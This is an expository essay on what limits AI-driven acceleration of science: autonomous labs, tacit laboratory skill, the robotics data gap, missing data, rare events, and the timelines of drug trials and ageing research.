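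GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. Ginkgo's robots mixed 78 recipes on each plate, four times each, left them for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each recipe had made. The model then analysed the results and designed the next batch. GPT-5 and the robots tested 29,527 recipes in six successive rounds over six months, and follow-up work brought the total to about 36,000.

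The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 in an earlier study from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Jewett said "it's a pretty big deal". But the comparison relies on his laboratory's published figure rather than a side-by-side test of both recipes. Smith's team also did not report testing a standard algorithm or human experts with the same robots, so it is hard to tell how much GPT-5 contributed.

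Results improved greatly in the fourth round, when several things changed at once. GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data analysis software and Jewett's study, and Ginkgo's staff supplied better bacterial extract and a new DNA template.

If each round needed one 20-hour wait for the reactions, six rounds needed five days, or less than 3% of the project's six months. Batches were spread over many plates, and people had to prepare materials, obtain new reagents and fix problems with the liquids. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. There was time for many more rounds of reactions, so better organisation and more machines could have shortened the project a great deal without speeding up the reactions.

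The study also had a problem with predictive validity. GPT-5 learned mostly from tiny wells, but the figures above come from larger tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. Of the six best recipes, the one with the lowest yield in the wells tied for the highest yield in the tubes. Six recipes that had already done well are too few to show how accurately results in the wells predict results in the tubes overall. However, when Smith and colleagues used one of these recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six of the proteins appeared in clearly visible amounts. Anyone who wanted to make one of the remaining six would need to run more experiments.

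### AutoDNA and long chains of steps

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles more complicated procedures. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it stored a 46-character sentence in DNA. Its AI agents designed a code and divided the sentence among 78 strands of eight letters each. The robots built the strands with an enzyme, read them back and recovered the sentence.

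The robots took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, and people only had to refill the chemicals. The method adds one letter to a strand at a time, so a single strand with the same letters would have needed 624 additions in a row. Each short strand needed only eight, and the robots could work on several together.

AutoDNA also improved its own procedure. Over five further rounds, its agents raised the success rate for adding a letter from 93% to about 98%, close to the best that human scientists had reported. For eight-letter strands, this raises the share that are perfect from 56% to 85%.

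Better scheduling also saved time. While searching for a good procedure, the system merged similar experiments and pipetted several tubes at once, which cut the total time from almost 24 hours to under seven. In another test, three users wanted the same equipment. The software moved one job from a busy heater to another instrument that could hold the right temperature, and all three jobs finished in 304 minutes instead of 473. Wu and colleagues show that software can remove waiting between steps without making the steps faster.

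Long procedures need very reliable machines. If each of 9,365 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping the run, only 39% of runs would finish without help. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1 run in 10,000 would finish. Real failures are less evenly spread, and some laboratories can recover from them automatically. At A-Lab, though, a jammed rack, a spill or a missing powder can halt work overnight until a graduate student logs in remotely to fix it.

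### When automation is worth the cost

Robots are most worthwhile for experiments that a laboratory repeats many times. If it takes 200 hours to program and test robots for a new assay (a laboratory test), and they then save two hours per run, the laboratory recovers the time after 100 runs. If it needs the assay only five times, doing the work by hand is much quicker.

Ashu Singhal, the president of Benchling, which sells laboratory software, told R&D World that roughly a third of experiments are repetitive enough to automate in-house and another third suit outside contractors. The rest are one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automating them. These proportions are a vendor's impressions rather than measurements. The same article cites a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit industry group, in which only 1% of life science professionals said AI was valuable in laboratory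 work with physical samples, while more than half said it helped with regulatory documents.

The article's example of success involves highly repetitive work. The drug company Merck has to test more than a million samples of blood and other material from vaccine trials. It automated this testing and reported a tenfold gain in efficiency.

AI could make automation worthwhile for experiments that are repeated far fewer times by reducing setup time. If an AI system cut the 200 hours to ten, five runs of the same assay would save as much time as the setup took. AutoDNA's agents already write their own control programs from instrument manuals. AutoLabs, a system at the US national laboratory PNNL, writes instructions for one of the laboratory's robots, and its developers say it can be adapted to others (PNNL, 2026). Someone still has to check that the instructions are safe. Argonne tests new procedures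 with water or other harmless liquids before using the real chemicals.

The cost of materials is harder to reduce. Smith and colleagues write that most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories comes from reagents and consumables such as plates, not from staff. Even if thinking and labour were free, most of the cost would therefore remain. Running ten times as many experiments would cost almost ten times as much, unless the laboratory used smaller volumes or cheaper reagents.

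### Connecting instruments and the work left for people

A robot must be able to communicate with the instruments to run an experiment. Manufacturers have traditionally used their own software and file formats, so engineers must write separate code to connect each machine. Published standards such as SiLA 2 and LADS give instruments a common way to accept commands and return data. AutoDNA instead translates each instrument's functions into simple commands, such as "set temperature", that its agents can combine. Benchling has launched a product that links instruments from several manufacturers to the records of each experiment.

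Common interfaces would make it easier to move an experiment from one laboratory to another, but they wouldn't make the equipment more adaptable. *Position* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes most existing automation as brittle and limited to particular tasks. It defines four levels of autonomy, from fixed scripts to laboratories that keep learning and can switch tools for unfamiliar work. AutoDNA moved a modest step up that scale when it replaced the busy heater, because it had to identify a different instrument that could do the same job.

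People also do more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. At Ginkgo, staff prepared the bacterial extract, loaded and unloaded materials, and wrote all the programs that ran the robots. When repeat measurements of the same recipe varied by more than 40%, staff changed the stock solutions and brought the typical variation down to 17%. They also did the final tests in tubes by hand. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had serious design flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to software that rejected experiments the robots could not physically perform.

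Much of this remaining work is routine, and robots may take it over as they become more dexterous. Animal experiments will be harder to speed up. Cameras and sensors can monitor mice around the clock, but people do most of the surgery and welfare checks. Ethical rules also require researchers to use as few animals as they can, so they can't test every combination in one enormous batch. Biology also limits the speed of experiments. A generation of mice takes about three months, so breeding an animal with several altered genes can take a year. A standard test of whether a drug causes cancer in rats lasts two years, however many rats the laboratory has.

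## Hands-on skill and data that no text contains

AI systems learn mostly from text, images and measurements that people have recorded. Much of what a skilled technician knows isn't in any paper or manual. Robots that might take over the technician's work have no archive of recorded movements as large as the web text used to train language models. Some scientific facts are also missing from every archive, because nobody has published them or nobody has been able to measure them yet.

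### Polanyi's cyclist and the TEA laser

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall to one side turns towards that side. Polanyi worked out that, for a given lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule. They learn to ride by practising, and knowing the rule would not stop a beginner from falling off.

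Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in physics in *The TEA Set* (1974). In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one. Anyone who had built the simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days.

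Collins later gave an example in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser needs a big, heavy capacitor, and someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then too long, so its inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current) is too high and the laser doesn't work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

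This knowledge was unwritten, but a single sentence could have conveyed it. People held back other information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The experts also gave the misleading impression that the electrodes had to match a set of equations very closely, which one laboratory found impossible. But another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

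A better reasoner could have avoided some of these problems. The effect of a long wire follows from known physics, so an AI system that checked every part of the circuit might well have noticed it. But the builders did not fully understand their lasers, and one had four contradictory theories of how his worked. The Canadians had built the first one by trial and error, with no earlier builders to visit. People can therefore rediscover missing know-how, but they need extra rounds of experiments to do it.

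Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, succeeding only in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to a lack of tacit knowledge. One Russian trick was to grease the thread that held the sapphire, sometimes by running it across the bridge of the nose. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial about the dispute, called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". Distrust between the two sides probably also contributed to the delay, so it is hard to say how many of the 20 years were due to missing skill.

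In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, so the world could partly lose the ability if designers stopped practising and trained no successors. Anyone who wanted to regain it would have to reinvent much of it, which would be slow but possible, since the first designers had no one to learn from either.

### A trial with 153 novices

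The largest test of whether AI can teach laboratory skills through conversation is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of biology tasks without a teacher. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best language models of the time.

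Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of those with the internet only (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show much about whether the models affected this outcome. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes the possibility of no effect. People with models also tended to get further through each task before they stopped.

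So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence. The trial also produced some evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge, since 55% of the people with only the internet managed to grow human cells. Experts had expected this to be hard to learn without a mentor because it relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

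A later analysis suggests that many participants failed because the models gave them bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) used notebooks and conversations to reconstruct what people in the language-model group had done on one task. Of the 60 who requested materials, only 29 used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Choosing the combination needed no manual skill. Twelve of the 29 (41%) succeeded, so the practical work was hard but less of a barrier than it appeared from the original figures. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

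Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with newer models, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about today's AI systems and even weaker evidence about systems that reason better than any human researcher.

### Judgement at the bench

Some scientists doubt that AI can match their practical skill. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on work in fields from nuclear fusion to primate behaviour. The interviewees gave three reasons for not using AI more in this work: mistakes could ruin months of effort or endanger people, AI is awkward to use in clean rooms and at remote field sites, and they thought it lacked an expert's tacit knowledge. For example, fusion researchers handle tiny fuel capsules with precision tools, partly by feel, and video can't capture that feel.

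The study is small and records opinions, mostly about chatbots, rather than testing what AI can do. Some of the scientists also wanted to keep doing the work themselves and preferred AI that would monitor experiments, organise the laboratory's knowledge or do chores.

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested AI agents' judgement directly in *LabBench*, using 20 decisions from real laboratory records that are unlikely to be online. They gave the agents the information the scientists had at the time and asked what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge, so they seem to have lacked a sense of which facts mattered. However, the criteria came from what each laboratory decided,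 which may not always have been the best choice, and the company that made the test is looking for partners in this field.

DeBardeleben suggests that young scientists develop this sense through repeated contact with instruments, failed runs and imperfect data, which teaches them what is normal so that they notice when something is odd. Published papers contain little of this. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test based on raw data from 100 routine tasks, points out that images selected for papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. An AI system could learn from the rejected images too, if laboratories kept and shared them.

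### Recording skill without putting it into words

Tacit knowledge is hard to put into words, but people can sometimes learn it by watching someone else. Both groups in the novice trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single language model, which suggests that watching helps in ways that reading doesn't. An AI coach could go further by watching the learner through a camera and correcting mistakes as they happen. The trial did not really test this, since 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image.

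Robots can also build skill through practice. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a system that checks the state of the laboratory while directing a robot and stores lessons from each attempt for later use. Its developers have shown that it can work in a real laboratory, but not that it matches a skilled technician. Touch is harder to learn from video, but force sensors in a robot's fingers can record it as numbers.

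A skill that one robot has learned can be copied within minutes to every robot with the same hardware, whereas each new technician needs weeks or months of training. The British physicists had to learn about the TEA laser one visit at a time. With robots, tacit knowledge might delay each new technique only once, instead of in every laboratory that wants to use it. How quickly robots can learn such skills depends largely on how much data they need.

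### Why robots have no equivalent of web text

The largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). A web page is a complete example of the text a language model has to produce. A robot has to turn camera images into suitable motor commands many times a second. A video of someone pouring a liquid doesn't include those commands or the forces on the person's fingers.

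In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of data.

Most of that kind of data comes from teleoperation, in which a person guides a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera video and the exact position of every motor. This produces exactly the data a robot needs, but each hour of recording takes at least an hour of skilled work and occupies a robot.

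Hand-held grippers with cameras let people record movement data without a robot. People carry them through kitchens, shops and factories and use them to pick things up. Xiaomi (2026) collected 100,000 hours (about 11 years) of movements this way, then added more than 7,200 hours from real robots.

Video of people at work is even more plentiful. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg says that recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from ordinary footage is extremely difficult. Developers get better data by asking people to wear cameras while they work. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours (about 114 years) of such video.

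Simulation can produce as much data as the available computers allow, including motor commands. It works well for teaching robots to walk or fly, but it is much less reliable for teaching them to handle objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across a surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Developers partly get round this by randomly varying the friction, weights and sizes during training, so that real conditions resemble one more variation. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. The training took about 13,000 years of simulated practice, and the hand still solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time.

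In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects simulation to become central to robot learning. He thinks robots will first learn by imitating people on a large scale, then improve by trial and error in simulations based on real scenes. Simulator errors would probably matter less for a robot that already had the basic skills, but simulations of the liquids, powders and soft tissue found in laboratories would still need to be checked against measurements.

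Robots that already have jobs can also collect data. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sorted more than 100 million packages over four years and recorded 22 years of data in the process. A much larger fleet would collect data much faster. Suppose 10,000 robots each worked eight hours every day:

10,000 × 8 × 365 = 29 million hours a year

Goldberg's 100,000 years come to about 876 million hours, so this fleet would close the gap in 30 years. A fleet of 300,000 robots would close it in one year, not counting the time needed to build them. But nobody will buy robots that can't do useful work, and robots that repeat one task produce repetitive data. Goldberg therefore recommends starting with narrow jobs, using traditional engineering to make the robots reliable enough to sell, and then moving to similar tasks as the data accumulate.

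### How much more data helps

Robot developers now have results showing how performance changes with the amount of data. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested robots on unfamiliar tasks after training on different amounts of data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) ran a similar test with first-person video on a simulated benchmark. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the company's figures for DYNA-2. The last column below shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in data.

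| Model | Training data | Success rate or score | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 hours | 17% to 44% | 13.5 points |
| DYNA-2 | 1,000 to 1 million hours | 20% to 53% | 11 points |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 10,000 hours | 71% to 80% | 4.4 points |

If these trends continued, GE-Act would reach 90% after about 75 million hours of data, which the imaginary fleet of 10,000 robots could record in under three years. DYNA-2 would need about 2.3 billion hours, more than twice Goldberg's estimate, which would take the same fleet nearly 80 years. These are crude extrapolations from different tests and kinds of data, and they mainly show that nobody yet knows whether the remaining gap is small or enormous.

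Averages also hide sudden improvements. DYNA-2 never turned a key in a lockbox when trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time when trained on a million. Gains can also level off. In one of the easier tests in *Open-HumanWAM*, the success rate stayed between 87% and 89% as the training video increased from 100 to 50,000 hours.

Some results suggest that Goldberg's target is too high. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 38,100 hours of data from public collections only, and argues that the data barrier may be lower than people assume. A robot may also need little data on a particular skill once it has plenty of general experience. In the GE-Act tests, one type of robot flipped objects successfully 20% of the time with only 1.2 hours of examples from robots of that type. This matters for research because a laboratory might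 have only an hour or two of recordings of a rare technique.

But 20% is far too low for laboratory work, where one failed step can ruin a long procedure. Precision is also a problem. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that coping with new objects and places is largely separate from fine physical accuracy, so data that improve one may do little for the other. Most of the large datasets cover household and commercial tasks, which seldom require the accuracy needed for brain surgery on a mouse.

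People learn with far less data. Someone aged 20 has been awake for about 117,000 hours, roughly a seven-thousandth of Goldberg's figure, and can learn to use a pipette in an afternoon. DYNA-2's training video covers more hours than anyone has spent awake, so the number of hours is probably not the main difference between people and robots. People also have a sense of touch, bodies that suit the task and whatever evolution has built into their brains. AI systems that were better at research than people might find training methods that need much less data, and they could test many of these methods on a computer before trying them on robots.

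### Unpublished failures and company secrets

Laboratories have already produced a lot of data that AI can't read. Scientists mostly publish experiments that worked, so the papers used to train a model contain few examples of what fails. DeBardeleben argues that records of failed experiments would help later systems avoid repeating them, as long as the records include each experiment's conditions.

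Chemists at Haverford College in Pennsylvania tested how useful such records are. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues reported training a model on nearly 4,000 reactions from their laboratory's notebooks, including many failures. When they used it to choose conditions for making new crystals, 89% of the attempts worked, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experienced chemists. The improvement came from data that would otherwise have gone unused, but it was modest and limited to a narrow area of chemistry.

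Companies also keep data secret because the data are valuable. A chip maker's records of which settings ruin a batch, or a drug company's tests of abandoned molecules, might save an outsider years of experiments. Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies trained a shared model on more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements without showing them to one another. Its predictions were slightly better than those of models trained on one company's data. Each company already had a lot of data, so an outsider with none might gain far more.

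Unlike the speed of an experiment, secrecy is a limit that a data owner could remove in a day by agreeing to share, though some owners won't. Nuclear weapons laboratories hold classified records that, as DeBardeleben notes, nobody can assemble elsewhere. Other records would be of little use even if released, because nobody wrote down the state of the instrument or the history of the sample.

### Waiting for an instrument or a rare event

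Some data is missing from every text because nobody has been able to make the measurement. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, but physicists didn't find it until 2012, after they had built the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, approved it in December 1994 and sent the first beam round it in September 2008. That took almost 14 years, even though CERN reused a 27-kilometre tunnel from an earlier machine. Nine days after the first beam, a faulty electrical joint damaged a row of magnets and stopped the collider for 14 months.

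Better reasoning could have shortened this, perhaps by catching the faulty joint. Some of the delay was also financial, because CERN's member countries at first planned to build the collider in two stages to spread the cost. But someone would still have had to make and test more than 1,200 superconducting magnets, each 15 metres long. Amodei's suggestion that AI might build accelerators faster is therefore plausible, but how much faster depends mostly on manufacturing. Once an accelerator is finished, scientists also have to share its limited beam time.

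Some observations depend on events that nobody can arrange. When a massive star explodes as a supernova, it releases a burst of neutrinos, particles that could reveal what happens in its core. The last supernova close enough to study this way was in 1987, and detectors caught only about two dozen neutrinos. Modern detectors would catch thousands from a supernova in our galaxy. Astronomers expect roughly two such supernovae a century, which gives about an 18% chance of at least one in the next ten years.

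Better instruments can sometimes shorten such waits by covering more of the universe. A gravitational-wave detector that can detect black hole collisions twice as far away covers eight times the volume, and records about eight times as many of them. The American LIGO detectors found three in their first four-month run, which ended in January 2016. By their fourth run, after several upgrades and with a European partner, they were finding one every few days. Extending the range is harder for neutrino detectors, because the number of neutrinos that reach them falls with the square of the distance. Astronomers still have to wait for a star to explode in or very near our galaxy to detect thousands of neutrinos from a single explosion.

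## Waiting times in clinical trials, development and ageing research

Doctors testing a heart drug have to wait for heart attacks to happen. They can shorten the wait by following more patients, since each one adds another chance of an event. But drug development also involves years of waiting for decisions, contracts and volunteers, and some effects take years to appear however many people receive the treatment.

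### Ten years from first dose to approval

New drugs normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety and dosing, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, sometimes thousands of people. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median time for all this, including approval, at 10 years in 2025. IQVIA is a company that runs trials for drug makers. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 8.9 years for 2024, so development has recently become slower. The main steps are these:

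| Step | Typical time | What sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding on and designing the next trial | 17 months across a programme (2024) | Organization |
| Preparing hospitals, contracts and approvals | 145 days per trial (2014–2018) | Organization |
| Recruiting patients | 16.3 months per trial (2025) | Mostly organization, but also how common the disease is |
| Treating and following patients | A few weeks to five years or more | Biology |
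| Closing the data after the last visit | 36 days per trial (2014–2018) | Organization |
| Review by the regulator | 8 to 12 months for a new drug in the United States | Organization |

The recruitment figure comes from Applied Clinical Trials, and the figure for the gap between trials comes from Roland (2025), in *Global Trends in R&D 2025*. The older averages come from CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial Timelines is Likely to Continue*. IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) attributes the latest rise in recruitment time largely to the number of cancer trials. The gaps between trials also grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

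Suppose a drug goes through three trials with 16 months of recruitment each, loses 20 months between trials and spends a year under review. That accounts for 80 of the 120 months and leaves about 40 for treatment, follow-up and analysis. This estimate is crude, because phase I usually recruits faster and the figures come from different datasets, but it suggests that organization takes more than half the time. By Amdahl's formula, eliminating that time would make development roughly three times as fast for a typical drug.

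Some of that organizational time is avoidable. In large heart trials in North America, a typical hospital took more than eight months to enrol its first patient after receiving the trial plan, while the fastest tenth took about three and a half. In animal testing, Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours, mainly because it keeps animals on site, has its test plans approved in advance and has veterinarians on standby. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, says AI can also help with drafting submissions, choosing hospitals and matching patients to trials, but she doubts that it will shorten trials much without changes in regulation.

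Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47% of drugs got through phase I, 28% through phase II and 55% through phase III, and regulators eventually approved 92% of those that companies submitted. Multiplied together, these rates give a drug entering phase I a 6.7% chance of approval, or about one in 15. Citeline's full analysis, which has the same title, puts the chance at 19.1% for blood diseases and 4.5% for respiratory diseases.

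### How many events a trial needs

A trial that counts heart attacks or deaths depends on the number of events more than on the number of patients. If half the patients get the drug, the trial needs roughly:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the event rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (counting both directions), and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. For a drug that lowers the hazard by 25%, HR is 0.75 and the trial needs about 508 events.

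The table below assumes that 5% of the remaining participants have an event each year.

| Reduction in hazard | Events needed | Time with 2,000 participants | Time with 10,000 participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3,800 | never enough | 9 years |
| 25% | 508 | nearly 6 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 88 | 11 months | 9 weeks |
| 75% | 22 | 11 weeks | 16 days |

Enrolling more participants therefore shortens a trial, but only up to a point. A trial of 100,000 people would record 508 events in about five weeks, but few preventive drugs reach their full effect that soon. Statins, which lower cholesterol, reduce heart attacks and strokes only about half as much in the first year as in later years. If a drug initially reduces risk by 12% instead of 25%, a short trial needs about 2,600 events, five times as many.

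Harms that appear late set a firmer limit on how quickly a drug can be tested. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm during the trial, researchers can be about 95% sure that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people over that length of time. But following a million people for one year would not reveal a harm that takes ten years to develop.

The wait for results matters most in pregnancy and childhood. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were between 15 and 22 when they fell ill. A larger trial could have confirmed much earlier that the hormone did not prevent miscarriage, but it could not have shown the cancers before the daughters reached that age. Better reasoning might have predicted the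 danger from animal experiments or chemistry. But showing that a treatment in pregnancy does not affect how well children read at seven takes more than seven years.

### Testing treatments for ageing

Laboratory mice live two to three years, which makes ageing research slow even in animals. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice that started taking it at 20 months. The age by which 90% of the animals had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. Starting with middle-aged mice saved more than a year, but the team still had to wait for the animals to die. A project that needs four such experiments in a row takes most of a decade.

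Teslo writes that proving a lasting effect on human ageing would mean following large numbers of people for decades. That is probably too pessimistic for a treatment that works quickly in old people. An adult's risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so a treatment that made 70-year-olds biologically a little over three years younger would cut their death rate by about 25%. Around 2% of people that age die each year, so a trial of 10,000 of them would take about two and a half years to record the 508 deaths needed to detect this reduction.

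A treatment that only slows ageing takes longer to show its effect. If it halved the speed of ageing, after one year people would be biologically half a year younger than they would have been without it, and their death rate would be only 4% lower. The difference would take between six and seven years to reach 25%. If the treatment had to begin at 30, when very few people die, a trial that counted deaths would take decades, so researchers would need some earlier sign that it was working.

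### Surrogate endpoints and ageing clocks

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. Surrogate endpoints have clearly worked in trials of HIV drugs. Early trials waited for patients to develop AIDS or die. Researchers then found that patients lived longer when drugs lowered the amount of virus in their blood. Since the late 1990s, American regulators have approved HIV drugs based on virus levels, usually measured after 24 or 48 weeks of treatment.

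A treatment can be harmful even when a correlation and a plausible mechanism both suggest it will help, and the standard example comes from heart medicine. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular heartbeats they had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

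Surrogate measures in cancer trials, such as tumour shrinkage, have a mixed record. Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that American regulators approved early between 2013 and 2017, mostly on the basis of surrogates. By 2024, follow-up trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for 43% of these uses. The drugs may still help patients in the other uses, since some follow-up trials were late or measured another surrogate.

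Surrogates also influence which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours. Regulators used quick surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours. Without a surrogate, a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to prove that an osteoporosis drug prevents fractures, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Only two new osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials. Getting bone density accepted as a substitute for fractures took 12 years, which Teslo attributes mainly to scattered trial data, weak funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process, not to difficult science. An AI system could have analysed the combined data in days, but companies would still have had to share them.

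The leading candidate markers of ageing are biological-age clocks, most of which measure chemical tags on DNA. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock used 353 places on the genome and estimated people's age to within about four years. Later clocks predict the risk of death instead. A clock could in principle show within months whether a treatment is working, which is why Amodei guesses that reliable markers of ageing may be the most important thing the field needs. He adds that they must still work once treatments are aimed at them. A drug might change the tags without making anyone live longer, just as the heart drugs improved the heartbeat without extending patients' lives.

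Current clocks do not agree well enough to be used that way. In 2023 Calen Ryan, Reem Waziry and colleagues applied several to blood from a two-year trial in which people ate less. One clock indicated that ageing had slowed by 2 to 3%, while others showed no clear change. To find out which clock is right, researchers need trials that recorded both clock readings and later deaths. They might get some of this evidence quickly by testing stored blood from old trials, but only for treatments already tried for long enough.

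### Trials that share patients, infect them or simulate them

Better trial designs can remove much of the organizational delay. RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for COVID-19, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after the researchers drafted the plan. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those who did not. The forms were short, and researchers took much of the data from existing health records.

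RECOVERY was a platform trial, which tests several treatments against one shared control group and can add or drop treatments as results arrive. Testing four drugs with 1,000 patients in each group takes 8,000 patients in separate trials but only 5,000 in a platform trial. Adaptive trials also adjust to interim results, for example by giving more patients the dose that looks best. According to Roland, only 19% of trials used such designs in 2024, so more could. Few trials for other diseases could match RECOVERY's speed, though, because it had hospitals full of eligible patients and its outcome was known within a month.

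In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers so that researchers don't have to wait for natural infections. American regulators approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in 2016 largely on such evidence. The vaccine prevented about 90% of moderate and severe cases among volunteers who drank cholera bacteria ten days after vaccination, and 80% among those who drank them three months after. Fewer than 200 volunteers took part, but the vaccine's maker also had to collect safety data on more than 3,000 people. The method suits infections that doctors can treat reliably, but it can't help with cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

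Simulated control groups replace some of the patients who would otherwise receive a placebo. One method uses a model trained on past patients to predict how each participant would have done without the drug. The European Medicines Agency endorsed a version of this in 2022 for trials that still include a real control group. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the actual outcomes, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction of about r². A correlation of 0.5 cuts the number by a quarter, and 0.8 cuts it by nearly two-thirds. Better AI predictions could shorten recruitment considerably, but the drug would still take just as long to act in each participant.

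### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

American law stopped requiring animal tests for new drugs in 2022, but companies mostly kept running them. In April 2025 the FDA, the American drug regulator, announced a plan to phase out many of these tests, beginning with antibody drugs. It wants to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, using computer models and lab-grown human cells instead. In December 2025 it proposed cutting or dropping six-month monkey studies for many antibodies.

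Supporters of the change point out that drugs often fail in people after passing animal tests. *Need for NAMs*, for example, collects clinical failure rates from 25 publications going back to 1963. But high failure rates do not show that the replacements would predict better, and researchers have to check the replacements against results in people. The time saved may also be modest, because companies often run the longest animal studies alongside early human trials.

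Two other changes affect how much human evidence a company needs. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, which let researchers combine earlier evidence with a trial's own data. A trial in children could draw on results in adults and enrol fewer patients, as long as the drug acts similarly in both. In February 2026 two senior FDA officials, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, wrote that the default requirement for approval would become one main trial with supporting evidence, instead of two main trials.

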